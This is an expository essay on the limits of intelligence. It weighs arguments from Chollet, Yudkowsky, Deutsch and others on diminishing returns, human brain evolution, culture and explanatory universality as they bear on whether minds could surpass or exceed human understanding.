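The argument from diminishing returns would apply even if people were far from any optimum. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, suggested asking about the "marginal returns to intelligence" the way economists ask how much more a farm would produce with one more worker. If the farm is short of land, the answer may be very little. Similarly, an intelligent mind needs data, time for experiments and permission from other people, and it can't break the laws of physics.

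Suppose a research project takes ten years, four spent thinking and six waiting for experiments. A mind that thought infinitely fast would still need six years. But if it designed its experiments so well that it needed only a third as many, it would finish in two. Amodei expected greater intelligence to make it possible to get around many such obstacles over time. He predicted that AI could bring 50 to 100 years of progress in biology within five to ten years. That is roughly a tenfold acceleration from millions of minds that he imagined working faster than people. He was therefore predicting steeply diminishing returns, but still much faster progress than humans make now.

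Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) that recursive self-improvement "is starting to happen across the industry". If so, AI systems may become more intelligent sooner than he had expected. This doesn't change his argument about the returns to intelligence, because cells would still take as long to divide.

Some tasks leave much more room for improvement than others. Noughts and crosses leaves none. The board has nine squares, so players can fill it in at most 362,880 different orders, and a computer can check them all almost instantly. If both players play perfectly, the game is a draw, so even a superintelligence could never beat a child who had learned the right replies.

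Chess looks similar in principle, since it also has a finite number of positions and a best result for each side. But there are around 10⁴⁴ legal positions, and a computer checking a billion per second would need more than 10²⁷ years to get through them all. Nobody knows how a perfect game would end. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and programs have improved greatly since. The best programs now draw most of their games against each other from the normal starting position, so they may be approaching a limit. That limit is far above human play, and nobody could have worked out how far by watching grandmasters.

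Measurement is the main limit on weather forecasting. The atmosphere is chaotic, so small errors in measuring its present state grow into large errors in the forecast. Suppose the error doubles every two days and the forecast becomes useless when the error has grown a hundredfold, which takes about 13 days. Instruments ten times as accurate would extend the forecast by less than a week, and forecasting a whole year ahead would require instruments about 10⁵³ times as accurate. Forecasting the real atmosphere is even harder, because errors in small features such as thunderstorms can double within hours.

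A better mind might get more out of the measurements we already have, or choose more useful places to take new ones. It might also design crops that survive any weather, which would make a perfect forecast less important. The limit on prediction would remain, but there could be other ways to achieve some of what people want predictions for.

In his Noahpinion essay, which Asia Times republished, the economist Noah Smith quotes Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who think that relatively few real tasks resemble chess. They argue that many other tasks, including some that people have great hopes or fears about, have a high "irreducible error" from randomness in the world, and that trained people are already close to that limit. They predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections, especially if those people work in teams and use simple tools.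 Smith similarly says that the mathematician Terence Tao seems superhuman when he talks about mathematics but might be no better than other clever people at choosing a restaurant.

Smith also considers why superhuman performance in mathematics has changed everyday life so little. He reports that an AI model disproved the Jacobian conjecture, which had been open for 87 years, while employment was largely undisturbed and productivity grew at a decent but unremarkable rate. We would expect this if intelligence had diminishing returns, but also if firms and governments took years to adapt to a new technology. We can't tell these explanations apart with only a few years of economic data.

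He does not conclude that machines will achieve little. The company Zeiss makes mirrors so smooth that if one were the size of Germany, its tallest bump would be a millimetre high. Nobody can write down how Zeiss does it, because the knowledge consists of many small techniques spread among its employees. Smith suggests that an AI system with sensors throughout a factory could find and test such techniques very quickly, even if it were no cleverer than the employees. If he is right, machines could achieve much more than people even in the situation Chollet describes, where raw intelligence has nearly reached its limit.

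### Whether one mind could replace a civilisation

Chollet's 2017 essay *The impossibility of intelligence explosion* argued against Good's prediction that machines would design ever better machines. Mind Matters (2018) quotes his claim that "the intelligence of a single human, over a single lifetime, cannot design intelligence". He reasoned that if one person could do it, one of the billions who have lived would have done it already. He expected civilisation as a whole to create superhuman AI, with the help of books, computers and science. In his view, those machines would contribute to civilisation as people do, and would be no more able than people are to design their successors alone.

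*superintelligence is a free lunch* quotes a similar argument from the science fiction writer Ted Chiang. He points out that many people have an IQ of 130 and some have 160, but none of them has been able to raise another person's IQ from 70 to 100. This may show only that living brains are hard to modify. An engineer can copy a program, change one part and compare the two versions, which no one can do with a person.

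Yudkowsky, writing for MIRI, replies that Chollet's argument would also have applied to chimpanzees. No chimpanzee has built a rocket, yet humans have walked on the Moon. Human players took centuries to develop the strategy of the board game Go, and no one could have rediscovered it alone. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero became better than any human after three days of playing against itself. So a single system can sometimes surpass what a whole civilisation has learned. But Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, and the program could play millions of games without waiting for anything in the outside world. Success at Go is weaker evidence about AI research, which requires real experiments.

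Yudkowsky also recalls a chess game that Kasparov won against thousands of people, who coordinated in an online forum and were led by four chess masters. He infers that people combine their thinking inefficiently because speech transmits so little information between brains. The game fairly illustrates how badly a crowd can coordinate, but thousands of amateurs choosing moves together are a poor model of a laboratory, where specialists divide up the work.

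Chollet also argued that if brains were the main constraint on solving problems, people with the highest IQs would solve problems that everyone else found impossible and would take over the world. Yudkowsky answers that the cleverest people still have ordinary human brains. Einstein's was not a hundred times larger than average, nor did it run ten thousand times faster. People are also unlikely to inherit a new mental ability that others lack. If an ability needed ten genetic parts, each carried by half the population, only about one person in a thousand would have them all, and natural selection would have little opportunity to favour any single part. The range of human ability is therefore weak evidence of how capable a differently built mind could be.

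Chollet's strongest evidence is the history of science. He claims that physics advanced about as much between 1900 and 1950 as between 1950 and 2000, even though scientists in the later period had better tools and more knowledge. Yudkowsky broadly agrees that recent progress has been linear, but he blames badly run institutions and expects a unified machine to avoid their problems. He offers little evidence for this explanation. Chollet's pattern is a good reason to doubt that adding more researchers of human ability produces proportionally more discoveries. It is weaker evidence about what much more capable researchers would achieve, because science has never had such researchers.

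Even Yudkowsky accepts some diminishing returns. He guesses that if AI researchers thought a thousand times faster, progress might speed up only fiftyfold, because they would still have to wait for their computers. But he argues that a limit can still be very high, just as a supernova's temperature is finite but far too hot for any protective suit.

### Whether intelligence is one quantity

Kevin Kelly, who asked why humans couldn't already be at the maximum, has also argued that intelligence is not one quantity. If it consists of many separate abilities, the phrase "smarter than humans" may have no clear meaning. Some versions of the intelligence explosion are vulnerable to this objection. The philosopher David Thorstad describes the singularity hypothesis as the claim that machines will quickly become "orders of magnitude more intelligent than their human creators". This wording makes sense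 only if intelligence has a scale on which one mind can have a hundred times as much as another.

*Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* develops the objection. Giving a mind a single score requires listing the kinds of task that matter and deciding how much weight each deserves. For any choice of tasks and weights, another equally plausible choice gives a very different result. Suppose one mind scores 9 for mathematics and 3 for tact, while another scores 5 and 6. With equal weights, the first wins by 12 to 11. If tact counts double, the second wins by 17 to 15. IQ tests don't solve this problem, because their puzzles may not predict other abilities in machines, even if they do in humans.

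But some comparisons don't depend on the weights. A mind that scored 9 for mathematics and 8 for tact would score higher overall than the second mind whenever both abilities had some weight. The usual definition of superintelligence needs only this kind of comparison, since it requires much better performance than humans in nearly all domains, not a higher combined score. Kelly could still doubt that any mind will be better at nearly everything, but that would be a claim about trade-offs between abilities and would need separate evidence.

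Yudkowsky's answer in the MIRI reply is more practical. Even if there is no sense in which a human is simply more intelligent than an octopus, he writes, "we have nuclear weapons and octopodes don't". If machines had a similar advantage over people, it would matter just as much, whatever we called it. The objection also doesn't support the ceiling claim, because if minds can't be ranked on a single scale, humans can't be near the top of it.

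## What apes and earlier hominins show

The last ancestor we share with chimpanzees lived six or seven million years ago. Some of its descendants crack nuts with stones, and others do algebra. Many people conclude that a further change to the brain, or a mind built differently, could leave us as far behind as we have left the apes. Their argument goes like this:

1. Human brains differ only modestly from the brains of other apes and of earlier hominins, the extinct species on our side of the split from chimpanzees.
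2. This difference let humans achieve far more, and grasp subjects that those animals could not.
3. Further changes of a similar size are possible.
4. A further change would do for the new mind roughly what the earlier one did for us.
5. So there could be minds that achieve much more than we do and grasp subjects that we can't.

The conclusion contradicts the ceiling claim and supports the incomprehension claim. The argument might still succeed against the first without establishing the second.

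### Brains and stone tools

| Species | When it lived | Brain volume (cubic centimetres) | Typical stone tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzee | Today | 275–500 | Unshaped hammers and anvils |
| *Australopithecus* | About 4 to 2 million years ago | 400–550 | Simple flakes, if any |
| *Homo erectus* | About 2 million to 100,000 years ago | 600–1,200 | Handaxes |
| *Homo sapiens* | The last 300,000 years | 1,050–1,500 | Blades, spear points and many others |

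The fossil ranges are approximate. The chimpanzee and modern human ranges come from Scott Alexander's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse*, which takes its human figures from a sample of only 46 men. As with the cow and the mouse, volume alone is a poor guide to what a brain can do. The largest and smallest brains in the sample differed by 450 cubic centimetres, nearly as much as the smallest differed from a large chimpanzee's, but all 46 men could presumably talk. Neanderthals may have had larger brains than ours.

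The typical tool of *Homo erectus* was the Acheulean handaxe, a teardrop-shaped stone with flakes struck off both faces to leave a sharp edge. The oldest are about 1.75 million years old. More than a million years later, hominins were still making handaxes of the same basic design, though the later ones are often thinner and more regular.

One explanation is that the makers lacked the mental capacity for anything more complicated. *Biology is only part of the story …* (Read and van der Leeuw, 2008) links the development of stone tools to the growth of human cognitive capacity, particularly working memory. Someone striking off a single flake can attend to one edge, but a handaxe maker has to consider two faces and an outline, and every blow changes them. A spear with a stone point also needs a shaft and something to bind the two together.

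But the handaxe may have lasted because it worked well, and *Homo erectus* may also have improved its wooden tools, most of which have rotted away. Our species also changed its tools slowly for most of its history, even though its brains were already about the size of ours today. A long period without progress is therefore weak evidence of a limited brain.

Neuron counts are better evidence for the first premise. The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel helped develop a method that breaks brain tissue down into a uniform liquid, so researchers can count the cell nuclei in a small sample and estimate the total. In *The remarkable, yet not extraordinary, human brain as a scaled-up primate brain* (2012), she concluded that the human brain has about 86 billion neurons, roughly as many as we would expect in a primate brain of its size. *Can a few non‐coding mutations make a human brain?* gives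 estimates of 28 billion for chimpanzees and 33 billion for gorillas.

*Eighty-six billion and counting* (Goriely, 2024) traces the popular figure of 86 billion neurons to the brains of four men. That sample is so small that the true average for men could be anywhere from 73 to 99 billion. A separate study of five elderly women found a range of 61 to 73 billion. At any figure from 61 to 99 billion, humans would still have between about two and three and a half times as many neurons as chimpanzees are estimated to have.

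Having more neurons is not enough to make an animal more intelligent. *The elephant brain in numbers* (Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues, 2014) reports 257 billion neurons in an African elephant's brain, three times the human figure. But 97.5% of them were in the cerebellum, a region at the back of the brain that helps to control movement. Only about 5.6 billion were in the cortex, the outer layer most closely associated with reasoning, where humans have about three times as many.

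Yudkowsky argues in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) that most of the difference between us and *Australopithecus* lies in how our brains process information. If quadrupling the brain's size had been enough to produce a human, he reasons, evolution would have done it much sooner, because selection can change an organ's size quickly. So the brain's size and general anatomy changed modestly, but nobody knows how much its processing changed.

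There is also no agreed scale for comparing such changes. Alexander considers a measure that relates brain size to body size, on which mice score 0.5, chimpanzees 2.5 and humans 7.5. Chimpanzees score five times as high as mice, and humans only three times as high as chimpanzees, but the difference in points is larger between chimpanzees and humans (5) than between mice and chimpanzees (2).

### Tests on apes and children

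According to the second premise, a modest difference opened up new subjects. The anthropologist Dwight Read has suggested how a few extra places in working memory could do this. In *Working Memory* (2008), he argues that chimpanzees can handle only two, or at most three, concepts at a time. His evidence includes nut-cracking, which requires the animal to coordinate a nut, a hammer and an anvil.

Read thinks this limit rules out recursion, which means applying an operation to its own result. Someone who understands "mother" can work out who their mother's mother is, and then their mother's mother's brother, but only by remembering each person while taking the next step. Grammar and family systems both rely heavily on recursion, so if Read is right, an animal with slightly too little working memory would have neither.

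*The prefrontal cortex* puts the chimpanzee's visual working memory at 2 ± 1 items, no more than a five-year-old's, and the human adult's at 7 ± 1. It also reports that rhesus monkeys needed more than three months of daily training to carry out a three-move plan correctly 90% of the time.

But few researchers have measured working memory in apes directly, and they disagree about how it compares with ours. Lind, Vinken and colleagues (2023), in *A test of memory for stimulus sequences in great apes*, investigate whether other animals have trouble remembering the order of events. An animal with that problem could not reliably tell "the dog chased the cat" from "the cat chased the dog", however many words it could remember. On either account, the human advantage would depend on a fairly simple change in memory.

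In 2007 Esther Herrmann and her colleagues gave the same set of tests to chimpanzees, orangutans and children aged two and a half. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* reports that the chimpanzees and children did about equally well on problems about the physical world, such as keeping track of hidden objects. But the children did much better on social tasks, including learning a solution by watching someone else. This suggests that children start out especially good at learning from other people, rather than better at reasoning in general.

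The chimpanzees were ten years old on average, while the children had most of their development ahead of them, so the comparison doesn't show that adult humans reason about physical things no better than chimpanzees do. The social difference may also be smaller than it looked. *Old and New Approaches to Animal Cognition* describes later studies in which chimpanzees watched a person who had a false belief about where an object was. The chimpanzees looked towards where the person would search, although they knew the object was no longer there.

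### A *Homo erectus* who sees nothing above

A hypothetical *Homo erectus* wonders whether anything could be cleverer than his species. He has never met a better toolmaker, and his people have made handaxes for a million years without finding a real improvement. They have solved every problem he can think of, or could solve it with more strength or time, so he concludes that nothing could be cleverer.

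He drew a false conclusion from accurate evidence. A person today might conclude that humans are at the top because we have never met a superior mind and can't think of an idea beyond us. We should trust that conclusion no more than his.

But the thought experiment can't show that the person today is wrong. A species that really had reached the maximum possible intelligence would have the same evidence as *Homo erectus*, and would reach a true conclusion by the same argument.

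*Homo erectus* probably could not have stated this argument, because its language, if it had one, may have been too simple to express the idea of every possible mind. People who think humans crossed a final threshold can therefore say that asking the question is a sign of having crossed it. We also have evidence that was unavailable to *Homo erectus*, including a theory of what any computer can compute.

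But people can state bad arguments as well as good ones, as when a six-year-old says that nobody could be stronger than her father. If the ability to ask about a ceiling shows that we have reached it, there must be some reason why no important ability comes after it. The thought experiment doesn't rule out such a reason, but it shows that we can't infer one from the absence of anything more intelligent than us.

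### Whether culture explains the gap

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues in *The Secret of Our Success* that humans dominate the planet mainly because of what we learn from each other. No individual is clever enough to invent most of what they need to survive. Henrich discusses the explorers Robert Burke and William Wills, who ran short of food in the Australian interior in 1861. They began eating nardoo, a fern that the local Yandruwandha people prepared safely. The explorers hadn't learned the Yandruwandha method, so they prepared it differently and wasted away even when they had plenty to eat.

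This weakens the analogy's second premise. If culture produced most of the difference between people and apes, a better brain might add much less than that difference suggests. Suppose each generation discovers *a* units of knowledge and retains a fraction *r* of what the previous generation knew. The total settles at *a* ÷ (1 − *r*). A species that discovers 1 unit per generation ends up with 1 unit if it retains nothing, 2 if it retains half, and 100 if it retains 99%.

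Now suppose humans discover three units per generation and retain 99%. We end up with 300 units, although each generation is only three times as inventive. Someone who saw only the totals would greatly overestimate how much better our brains were. Tripling inventiveness again would triple the total, not multiply it by another 300.

The spread of modern humans also fits the culture explanation. In Clearer Thinking's *Human evolution and AI evolution* (2024), Dwarkesh Patel describes how a group of perhaps 1,000 to 10,000 people began to displace the other human species of Europe and Asia some 50,000 to 60,000 years ago. He thinks no very large genetic change could have caused this. The geneticist David Reich suggested to him that the group had found a way to stop losing its knowledge whenever important elders died. Patel was not fully satisfied, because people had already been able to talk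 for a long time, and he said he didn't know what had changed.

Still, culture needs brains that can use it. Since the 1930s, people have raised several chimpanzees in human homes. Some learned dozens of signs, but none learned to talk like a school-age child. Yudkowsky doubts that chimpanzees would understand linear algebra even after a million years with a machine that could transfer skills directly between their brains.

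Culture may also be one reason brains improved. According to *Machiavellian strategist or cultural learner?*, one leading explanation for the roughly threefold increase in our brain size is that culture and brains helped each other grow. Once there was more to learn, better learners had an advantage, and they left still more for others to learn. The main rival explanation is that people needed bigger brains to outwit each other.

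*Cognitive differences between orang-utan species* (Forss, Willems and colleagues, 2016) tested whether opportunities to learn from others lead to better individual problem-solving. Wild Sumatran orangutans are more sociable than Bornean ones, so they have had more such opportunities over many generations. In zoos, where both species lived in similar conditions, the Sumatrans solved problems better and were more cautious. The two species may differ in other relevant ways, but this result is what we would expect if selection for social learning had also improved general intelligence.

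If Henrich's explanation is right, we should expect less from brainpower alone, though it still matters. Minds could also surpass ours by sharing knowledge better. In the model, retaining 99.9% instead of 99% would multiply the total by ten. Yudkowsky points out that we can't copy an expert's skill into another person's head, so each new physicist spends many years relearning what others already know. A program that can copy itself avoids this relearning.

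Quintin Pope, whose argument Patel describes in the same interview, doubts that AI will suddenly leap ahead as humans did when they began to accumulate knowledge. Developers can already train each new AI system on the data they used for the last one, so AI has never had to relearn its culture as humans do. This is a reason to expect slower progress, but not to expect progress to stop at the human level.

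### Whether we crossed a final threshold

A different objection is that the change from apes to humans could happen only once, because an animal either has general intelligence or lacks it, and nothing more general is possible. In Greg Egan's novel *Schild's Ladder*, a mathematical theorem guarantees this, so there are no superintelligences even though many human-level minds run on fast computers. DragonGod, writing on the forum LessWrong, defends a similar view. He accepts that we may be the "dumbest universal learners", but he thinks all universal learners can grasp the same things and differ only in how efficiently they do it. David Deutsch has the most developed argument for such a threshold, based on computational universality.

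Another contributor asked DragonGod where the threshold for being a universal learner was, and whether a person with an IQ of 70, 80 or 90 would meet it. If there is a sharp line among living people, it is odd that nobody can find it. If people are instead universal learners to different degrees, some other mind might be one to a greater degree than any of us. DragonGod could answer that the line runs between humans and apes, and that people differ only in speed and memory. He would then need evidence for the line besides the size of the gap between humans and apes, because culture could explain much of that gap.

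Yudkowsky accepts that hominins probably crossed some important thresholds, but he is "extremely skeptical" that all of them are behind us. We evolved recently, and he can easily name abilities we lack, such as rewriting our own mental processes or expanding onto new hardware. He thinks we might be only slightly past the threshold for grasping abstract ideas. This is a guess, because he can't measure how far past it we are, but neither can the people who think no thresholds remain.

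Nick Bostrom writes in *Superintelligence* that we are probably "the stupidest possible biological species capable of starting a technological civilization" (quoted on organism.earth). The blog post *How intelligent are we?* explains the reasoning. Evolution raised hominin intelligence slowly, while civilisation developed very quickly. Farming began only about 12,000 years, or around 480 generations, ago. The first species able to start a civilisation would therefore do so before it had time to become much cleverer, and its members would still be close to the minimum intelligence needed when they began to wonder how intelligent they were.

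However, *Homo sapiens* had existed for nearly 300,000 years before anyone farmed, so our ancestors may have passed the minimum long before then. People then took up farming independently in several parts of the world within a few thousand years, as the last ice age ended, which makes a change in climate a more likely trigger than a final increase in intelligence. We may therefore be somewhat above the minimum, although 300,000 years is still short compared with the millions of years in which hominin brains had been growing.

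Bostrom's suggestion is a good reason to doubt the ceiling claim if the minimum intelligence needed to start a civilisation is unrelated to the maximum a mind can reach. But those who believe in a final threshold think the two are connected, because a species needs general intelligence to start a civilisation and no further kind of intelligence exists. Bostrom's argument assumes that a higher level exists, so it can't refute this view.

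### How much one transition can tell us

Yudkowsky looks for signs that hominin evolution had reached diminishing returns, and he finds none. Returns could diminish even without a final threshold, as they do with bicycles, where the first improvements make a great difference and later ones save a few grams. In that case, one successful change in the past might tell us little about the next.

He first argues that if improvements had become much harder, each one should have taken much longer than the last. Brain volumes provide a rough check. Hominin brains had a volume of about 450 cubic centimetres three million years ago, 900 one and a half million years ago, and 1,350 recently. They grew by about 450 cubic centimetres in each period, which fits his description of steady or slightly accelerating growth. But in percentage terms growth slowed from 100% to 50%, so the pattern depends partly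 on how we measure it.

Yudkowsky also argues from the energy brains use. Suppose a mutation lets a brain do the same work with 19% of the body's energy instead of 20%. If more thinking brought little extra benefit, selection would favour a smaller brain and use the saved energy elsewhere, just as someone whose rooms are already bright enough will use less electricity after buying efficient bulbs. Hominin brains grew instead, despite the extra energy they used and the danger of giving birth to large-headed babies. He infers that improvements in how brains worked had increased the benefit of having a large one.

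He also uses the mathematics of natural selection. A mutation that increases its carriers' fitness by a small fraction *s* has about a 2*s* chance of spreading through the whole population. If it does, it takes about 2 ln(*N*) ÷ *s* generations in a population of *N*. With an advantage of 3% and a population of 500,000, the mutation has a 6% chance of spreading and takes about 875 generations. With an advantage of 0.03%, it has a 0.06% chance and takes about 87,500 generations, or more than two million years. If the benefit of each new mutation had fallen that far, the brain would almost have stopped evolving.

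These arguments are fairly strong evidence that returns did not collapse before *Homo sapiens* appeared, but they are less informative about what happened afterwards. Yudkowsky thinks there has been no strong selection for larger brains in very recent evolutionary history, and he accepts that the benefits of further intelligence may have levelled off. All his evidence also concerns the number of descendants. John von Neumann, perhaps the most gifted mathematician of his time, had one child, so this number can be a poor measure of intellectual ability.

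He also argues, less convincingly, that if returns were diminishing, other species should nearly have caught up with us, just as many species have evolved similarly effective poisons. But some species had nearly caught up. Several kinds of human, including Neanderthals, were alive 50,000 years ago, and we have no close competitors now partly because the others went extinct, probably with our ancestors' help.

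Another worry is that the step from apes to humans was a fluke. Nobody would be around to ask about it on a planet where it never happened, so the fact that it happened here can't show that it was easy. Yudkowsky replies with an example about picking locks. Suppose many people each have five hours to open five locks, and every lock takes far longer than that on average. A few people will be lucky enough to open all five. Among them, the average time spent on each lock will be about the same, even if one lock is ten times as hard as another.

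If the evolution of intelligence required a handful of extremely unlikely steps, they should be spread across Earth's history, hundreds of millions of years apart. The step from apes to humans took only about six million years, so it probably wasn't one of them and doesn't seem to have needed much luck, even if the evolution of apes did.

Alexander speculates that humans may be to brainpower what whales are to size. Whales descend from much smaller land animals, and once they lived in the sea, where an animal can grow very large, they became far larger than anything on land. If humans are similar, intelligence is easy to increase once the conditions are right. The comparison supports both those who think minds can surpass ours and those who expect a limit, since whales far outgrew their ancestors but can't keep growing forever.

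The analogy with apes gives less support to the claim that we couldn't understand a superior mind. We can't explain algebra to a chimpanzee because it can't follow an explanation of anything that complicated, and Vinge thought that a dog's mind would never reach human insight even if it ran much faster. Humans can follow long explanations, use notation and ask questions when they get stuck, so a superior mind could teach us in ways that we can't teach apes. It might still have ideas that it couldn't explain to us, but the difference between apes and humans is not good evidence of this, because apes can't follow the explanations we would need to test it.

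## The argument that humans can understand anything

David Deutsch thinks humans can understand anything that any other mind can. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) he calls humans universal explainers, meaning that they have *explanatory universality*, the ability to create and grasp any explanation. In his view, humans crossed a threshold that no living ape has crossed, and there is no higher one. His argument goes roughly like this:

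1. Thinking is a form of computation.
2. A brain can perform any computation, given enough time and memory.
3. Technology can give a brain as much speed and memory as any other mind has.
4. A mind that can create explanations at all can create any explanation.
5. Humans can create explanations.
6. So no other mind could understand something that humans could not.

Deutsch told Patel in a 2022 interview that half of his case is about hardware (the first three premises here) and half is about software (the next two). If the whole argument works, the incomprehension claim is false. The argument gives less support to the ceiling claim, because a faster mind could still achieve much more than people until people acquired the same technology.

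### The jump to universality

People sometimes improve a system slightly, for a narrow purpose, and find that it can now do everything in its domain. Deutsch calls this a "jump to universality", and number systems are one of his examples. The largest basic Roman numeral is M, which stands for 1,000, so writing a billion with only the basic symbols would take a million Ms. We can write a billion with ten digits because a digit's value depends on its position, and we can write any larger number without adding a new symbol.

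Logic circuits show more clearly why there may be nothing left to add after a jump. An AND gate turns its output on when both its inputs are on, and an OR gate does so when at least one is. If an engineer uses only these gates, then however many she connects, turning on another input will never turn the output off, so she can't build a circuit that lights a lamp only when a switch is off.

If she adds NOT gates, which reverse their input, she can build a circuit for any rule that connects a fixed number of switches to a lamp. For each combination of switches that should light the lamp, she uses AND and NOT gates to detect exactly that combination. Then she joins the detectors with OR gates. A fourth kind of gate might make her circuits smaller, but it wouldn't let her implement any new rules.

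With memory and a way to repeat steps, circuits like these make a universal computer. In Walker's *David Deutsch & Steven Pinker (First Ever Public Dialogue)*, Deutsch says that even his washing machine contains one. Manufacturers used to design special electronics for washing machines, but general-purpose chips are now so cheap that programming one costs less. Pinker, a Harvard psychologist, objects that nobody should try to play video games on a washing machine's chip. Deutsch agrees that people will always want specialised screens and controls, but thinks this doesn't affect his point about the computation.

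Deutsch also proved that a universal quantum computer, which uses quantum mechanics to do some calculations much faster, can compute whatever any other quantum computer can. He concludes that it can perform any computation that any physical object can, which would include an alien's brain. An ordinary computer can in principle calculate the same things, but it may take too long to be practical. The obvious way to keep track of 300 qubits, the units of quantum memory, requires about 2³⁰⁰ numbers, more than there are atoms in the observable universe.

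### Running a program without understanding it

A person who could run any program that a superior mind runs might still not understand anything by running it. The philosopher John Searle described a case in 1980 that shows why. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a rulebook in English. People outside pass him questions in Chinese. He looks up the shapes, follows the rules and passes back other shapes, which are sensible answers in Chinese. He is running a program for Chinese conversation, but he doesn't understand the questions or his answers.

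Searle concluded that running a program is never enough for understanding. Many critics replied that the man is only one part of a system, and that the whole system understands Chinese. The incomprehension claim doesn't depend on who is right. If the rulebook described a superior mind's thoughts about physics, Searle and these critics would disagree about whether the whole room understood the physics, but neither would say that the man did.

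He would also be extremely slow. A language model with 500 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers it calculates with) takes roughly a trillion arithmetic steps to produce one word or part of a word, if it uses every parameter. At one step a second, he would need about 31,700 years. A reply of twenty words would take him more than 600,000 years, about twice as long as *Homo sapiens* has existed.

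Computational universality is also too common to explain why humans understand things. Mathematicians have designed a universal Turing machine with only 22 rules. The chip in Deutsch's washing machine understands nothing, yet it needs only more memory to be universal.

People can also understand things they can't compute. Deutsch told Patel that a law of physics might contain a function that no computer could evaluate. Physicists couldn't make some predictions, but they could still call the function *f*(*x*) and study its properties. This is a good answer to the claim that uncomputable laws would make physics incomprehensible. But if people can understand a function without computing it, and vice versa, showing that humans can compute everything another mind can doesn't show that they can understand everything it can.

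Deutsch gives a better model of understanding with the example of Brett Hall, who often says he would like to speak Mandarin. Deutsch describes learning Mandarin as acquiring a program, and says that Hall's hardware doesn't prevent this. If Hall did learn it, he would connect the words with things, make up his own sentences and notice other people's mistakes, none of which the man in Searle's room can do. To understand a superior mind's ideas, humans would have to be able to learn them as Hall could learn Mandarin.

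Universality doesn't guarantee that humans could understand everything. An engineer can load any program into a computer with enough memory, but a student has to build each new idea from ideas she already has.

The second premise also assumes enough memory, and an unaided human's memory is finite. Deutsch accepts that real computers have finite memory too, but he told Walker that the one he was using for their video call behaved exactly like a universal machine because the call came nowhere near its limits. That is fair, but we don't know whether the same is true of the hardest explanations, which might be too large for a brain to hold. Paper can store what doesn't fit, but as Towell objected to Chollet, it doesn't enlarge working memory.

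### Aliens with different brains

Martin Rees objected, as Deutsch described it to Patel, that aliens might understand something beyond quantum mechanics that we can't, just as we understand quantum mechanics and apes don't. In his view, extra speed and memory wouldn't help us, because the aliens' brains would have hardware adapted to concepts that ours can't form.

Deutsch replied that any such hardware could only be another computer. He gave the example of someone born without the part of the brain that makes love possible. That part interacts with the rest of the brain through neural signals and changes in chemical levels. An artificial device could compute which signals to send and which chemicals to adjust, and the person could then feel love. Similarly, if the aliens have a part that lets them understand their physics, engineers could build us a copy.

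This is a strong reply to the idea that evolution has left us permanently unable to understand some subjects, but the same reasoning applies to apes. Deutsch told Patel that someone could program an ape with a fully human intellect by making intricate changes to its neurons, though he thought this would be highly immoral because it would create a person in "deficient brain hardware". If people can understand alien physics because engineers could add the missing parts, then apes can understand quantum mechanics in the same sense. An unaltered ape still can't, and Rees worries that we are in the same position.

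Deutsch could answer that humans would build the device themselves, while an ape would need someone else to operate on it. That is a real difference, but we could build the device only if we could work out how the alien's brain does what it does, so the hardware half of the argument relies on the software half.

It is also unclear whether the person or the computer would be doing the understanding. If a woman connects a very fast computer to her brain but a tenth of each thought still has to happen in her neurons, she can think at most ten times as fast as before. To keep up with a mind a million times faster than hers, she would have to move almost all her thinking into the computer.

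She might do this gradually. Deutsch and Pinker discussed a person whose neurons are replaced one at a time by silicon chips. Deutsch thinks the person wouldn't notice. Pinker said an outside observer certainly wouldn't, but for the person it might be like falling asleep. If Deutsch is right, an enhanced woman who understands alien physics could be the same person who once didn't, just as an adult who understands calculus was once a baby. Deutsch can then say that humans are able to come to understand alien physics, in the same sense that babies are able to come to understand calculus. But a baby can't yet check an engineer's calculations, and humans who haven't been enhanced might likewise be unable to check alien physics.

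Deutsch's argument would become empty if every enhanced thinker counted as human. His *Beyond Reward and Punishment* (2019) uses the word "people" for all minds that create explanations, including artificial ones. A review of *The Beginning of Infinity* on the website Fourmilab lists "our own intellectually transcendent descendents" among the tools we might build to explain the universe. If we count their understanding as ours, we could refute the claim that some minds would be beyond our understanding by building one.

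### Whether explaining is all or nothing

*The Beginning of Infinity* defines a good explanation as one that is hard to change while still accounting for what it explains. The ancient Greeks said that winter came because the goddess Demeter was grieving for her daughter, who had to spend part of each year in the underworld. A storyteller could replace grief with anger, or Demeter with a different god, and the story would account for winter just as well. Today we explain the seasons by the tilt of the Earth's axis, which is hard to change because the tilt also determines where the sun rises and implies that Australia has summer while Greece has winter.

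Deutsch follows the philosopher Karl Popper in thinking that people find good explanations by guessing and then criticising their guesses. They can guess about anything, and they can also criticise their methods of criticism. The Deep Dish's *Book review* says Deutsch concludes that a mind either can create explanations or cannot, and that a mind with this ability can use it without limit. According to the review, he thinks that saying otherwise appeals to the supernatural, because only a god could impose such an arbitrary limit.

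But a limit can exist without a god imposing it. A circuit built only from AND and OR gates can follow many rules, but not all of them. We know that adding NOT gates removes this limit because we can describe every possible rule and show how to build a circuit for it. Nobody has a similar description of every possible explanation, so nobody can prove that guessing and criticism would reach them all. Deutsch's fourth premise is therefore a conjecture, even if the first three are correct.

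When Patel asked what could falsify the claim that humans can understand anything, Deutsch said that no experiment could. He argued that anyone who calls a problem insoluble must explain why. Without an explanation, he said, the assertion is no better than saying that a robot with a few minutes of prepared speech had just replaced Patel. Mathematicians met this standard when they proved that some propositions are undecidable. Deutsch's rule is good advice for a scientist deciding whether to give up on a problem, but a limit can exist before anyone can explain it. For example, Deutsch points out that a dog caught in a bush can only shake itself, because it lacks the idea of making things temporarily worse to get out. The dog has this limit even though it couldn't tell us which idea it lacks.

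In his dialogue with Walker, Deutsch also points out that in 1900 nobody would have expected uranium to help people generate as much electricity as they wanted. A machine that was incapable of thinking about uranium could never have invented nuclear power. He concludes that a creative machine must be free to think about anything. But there might also be ideas that humans can't form.

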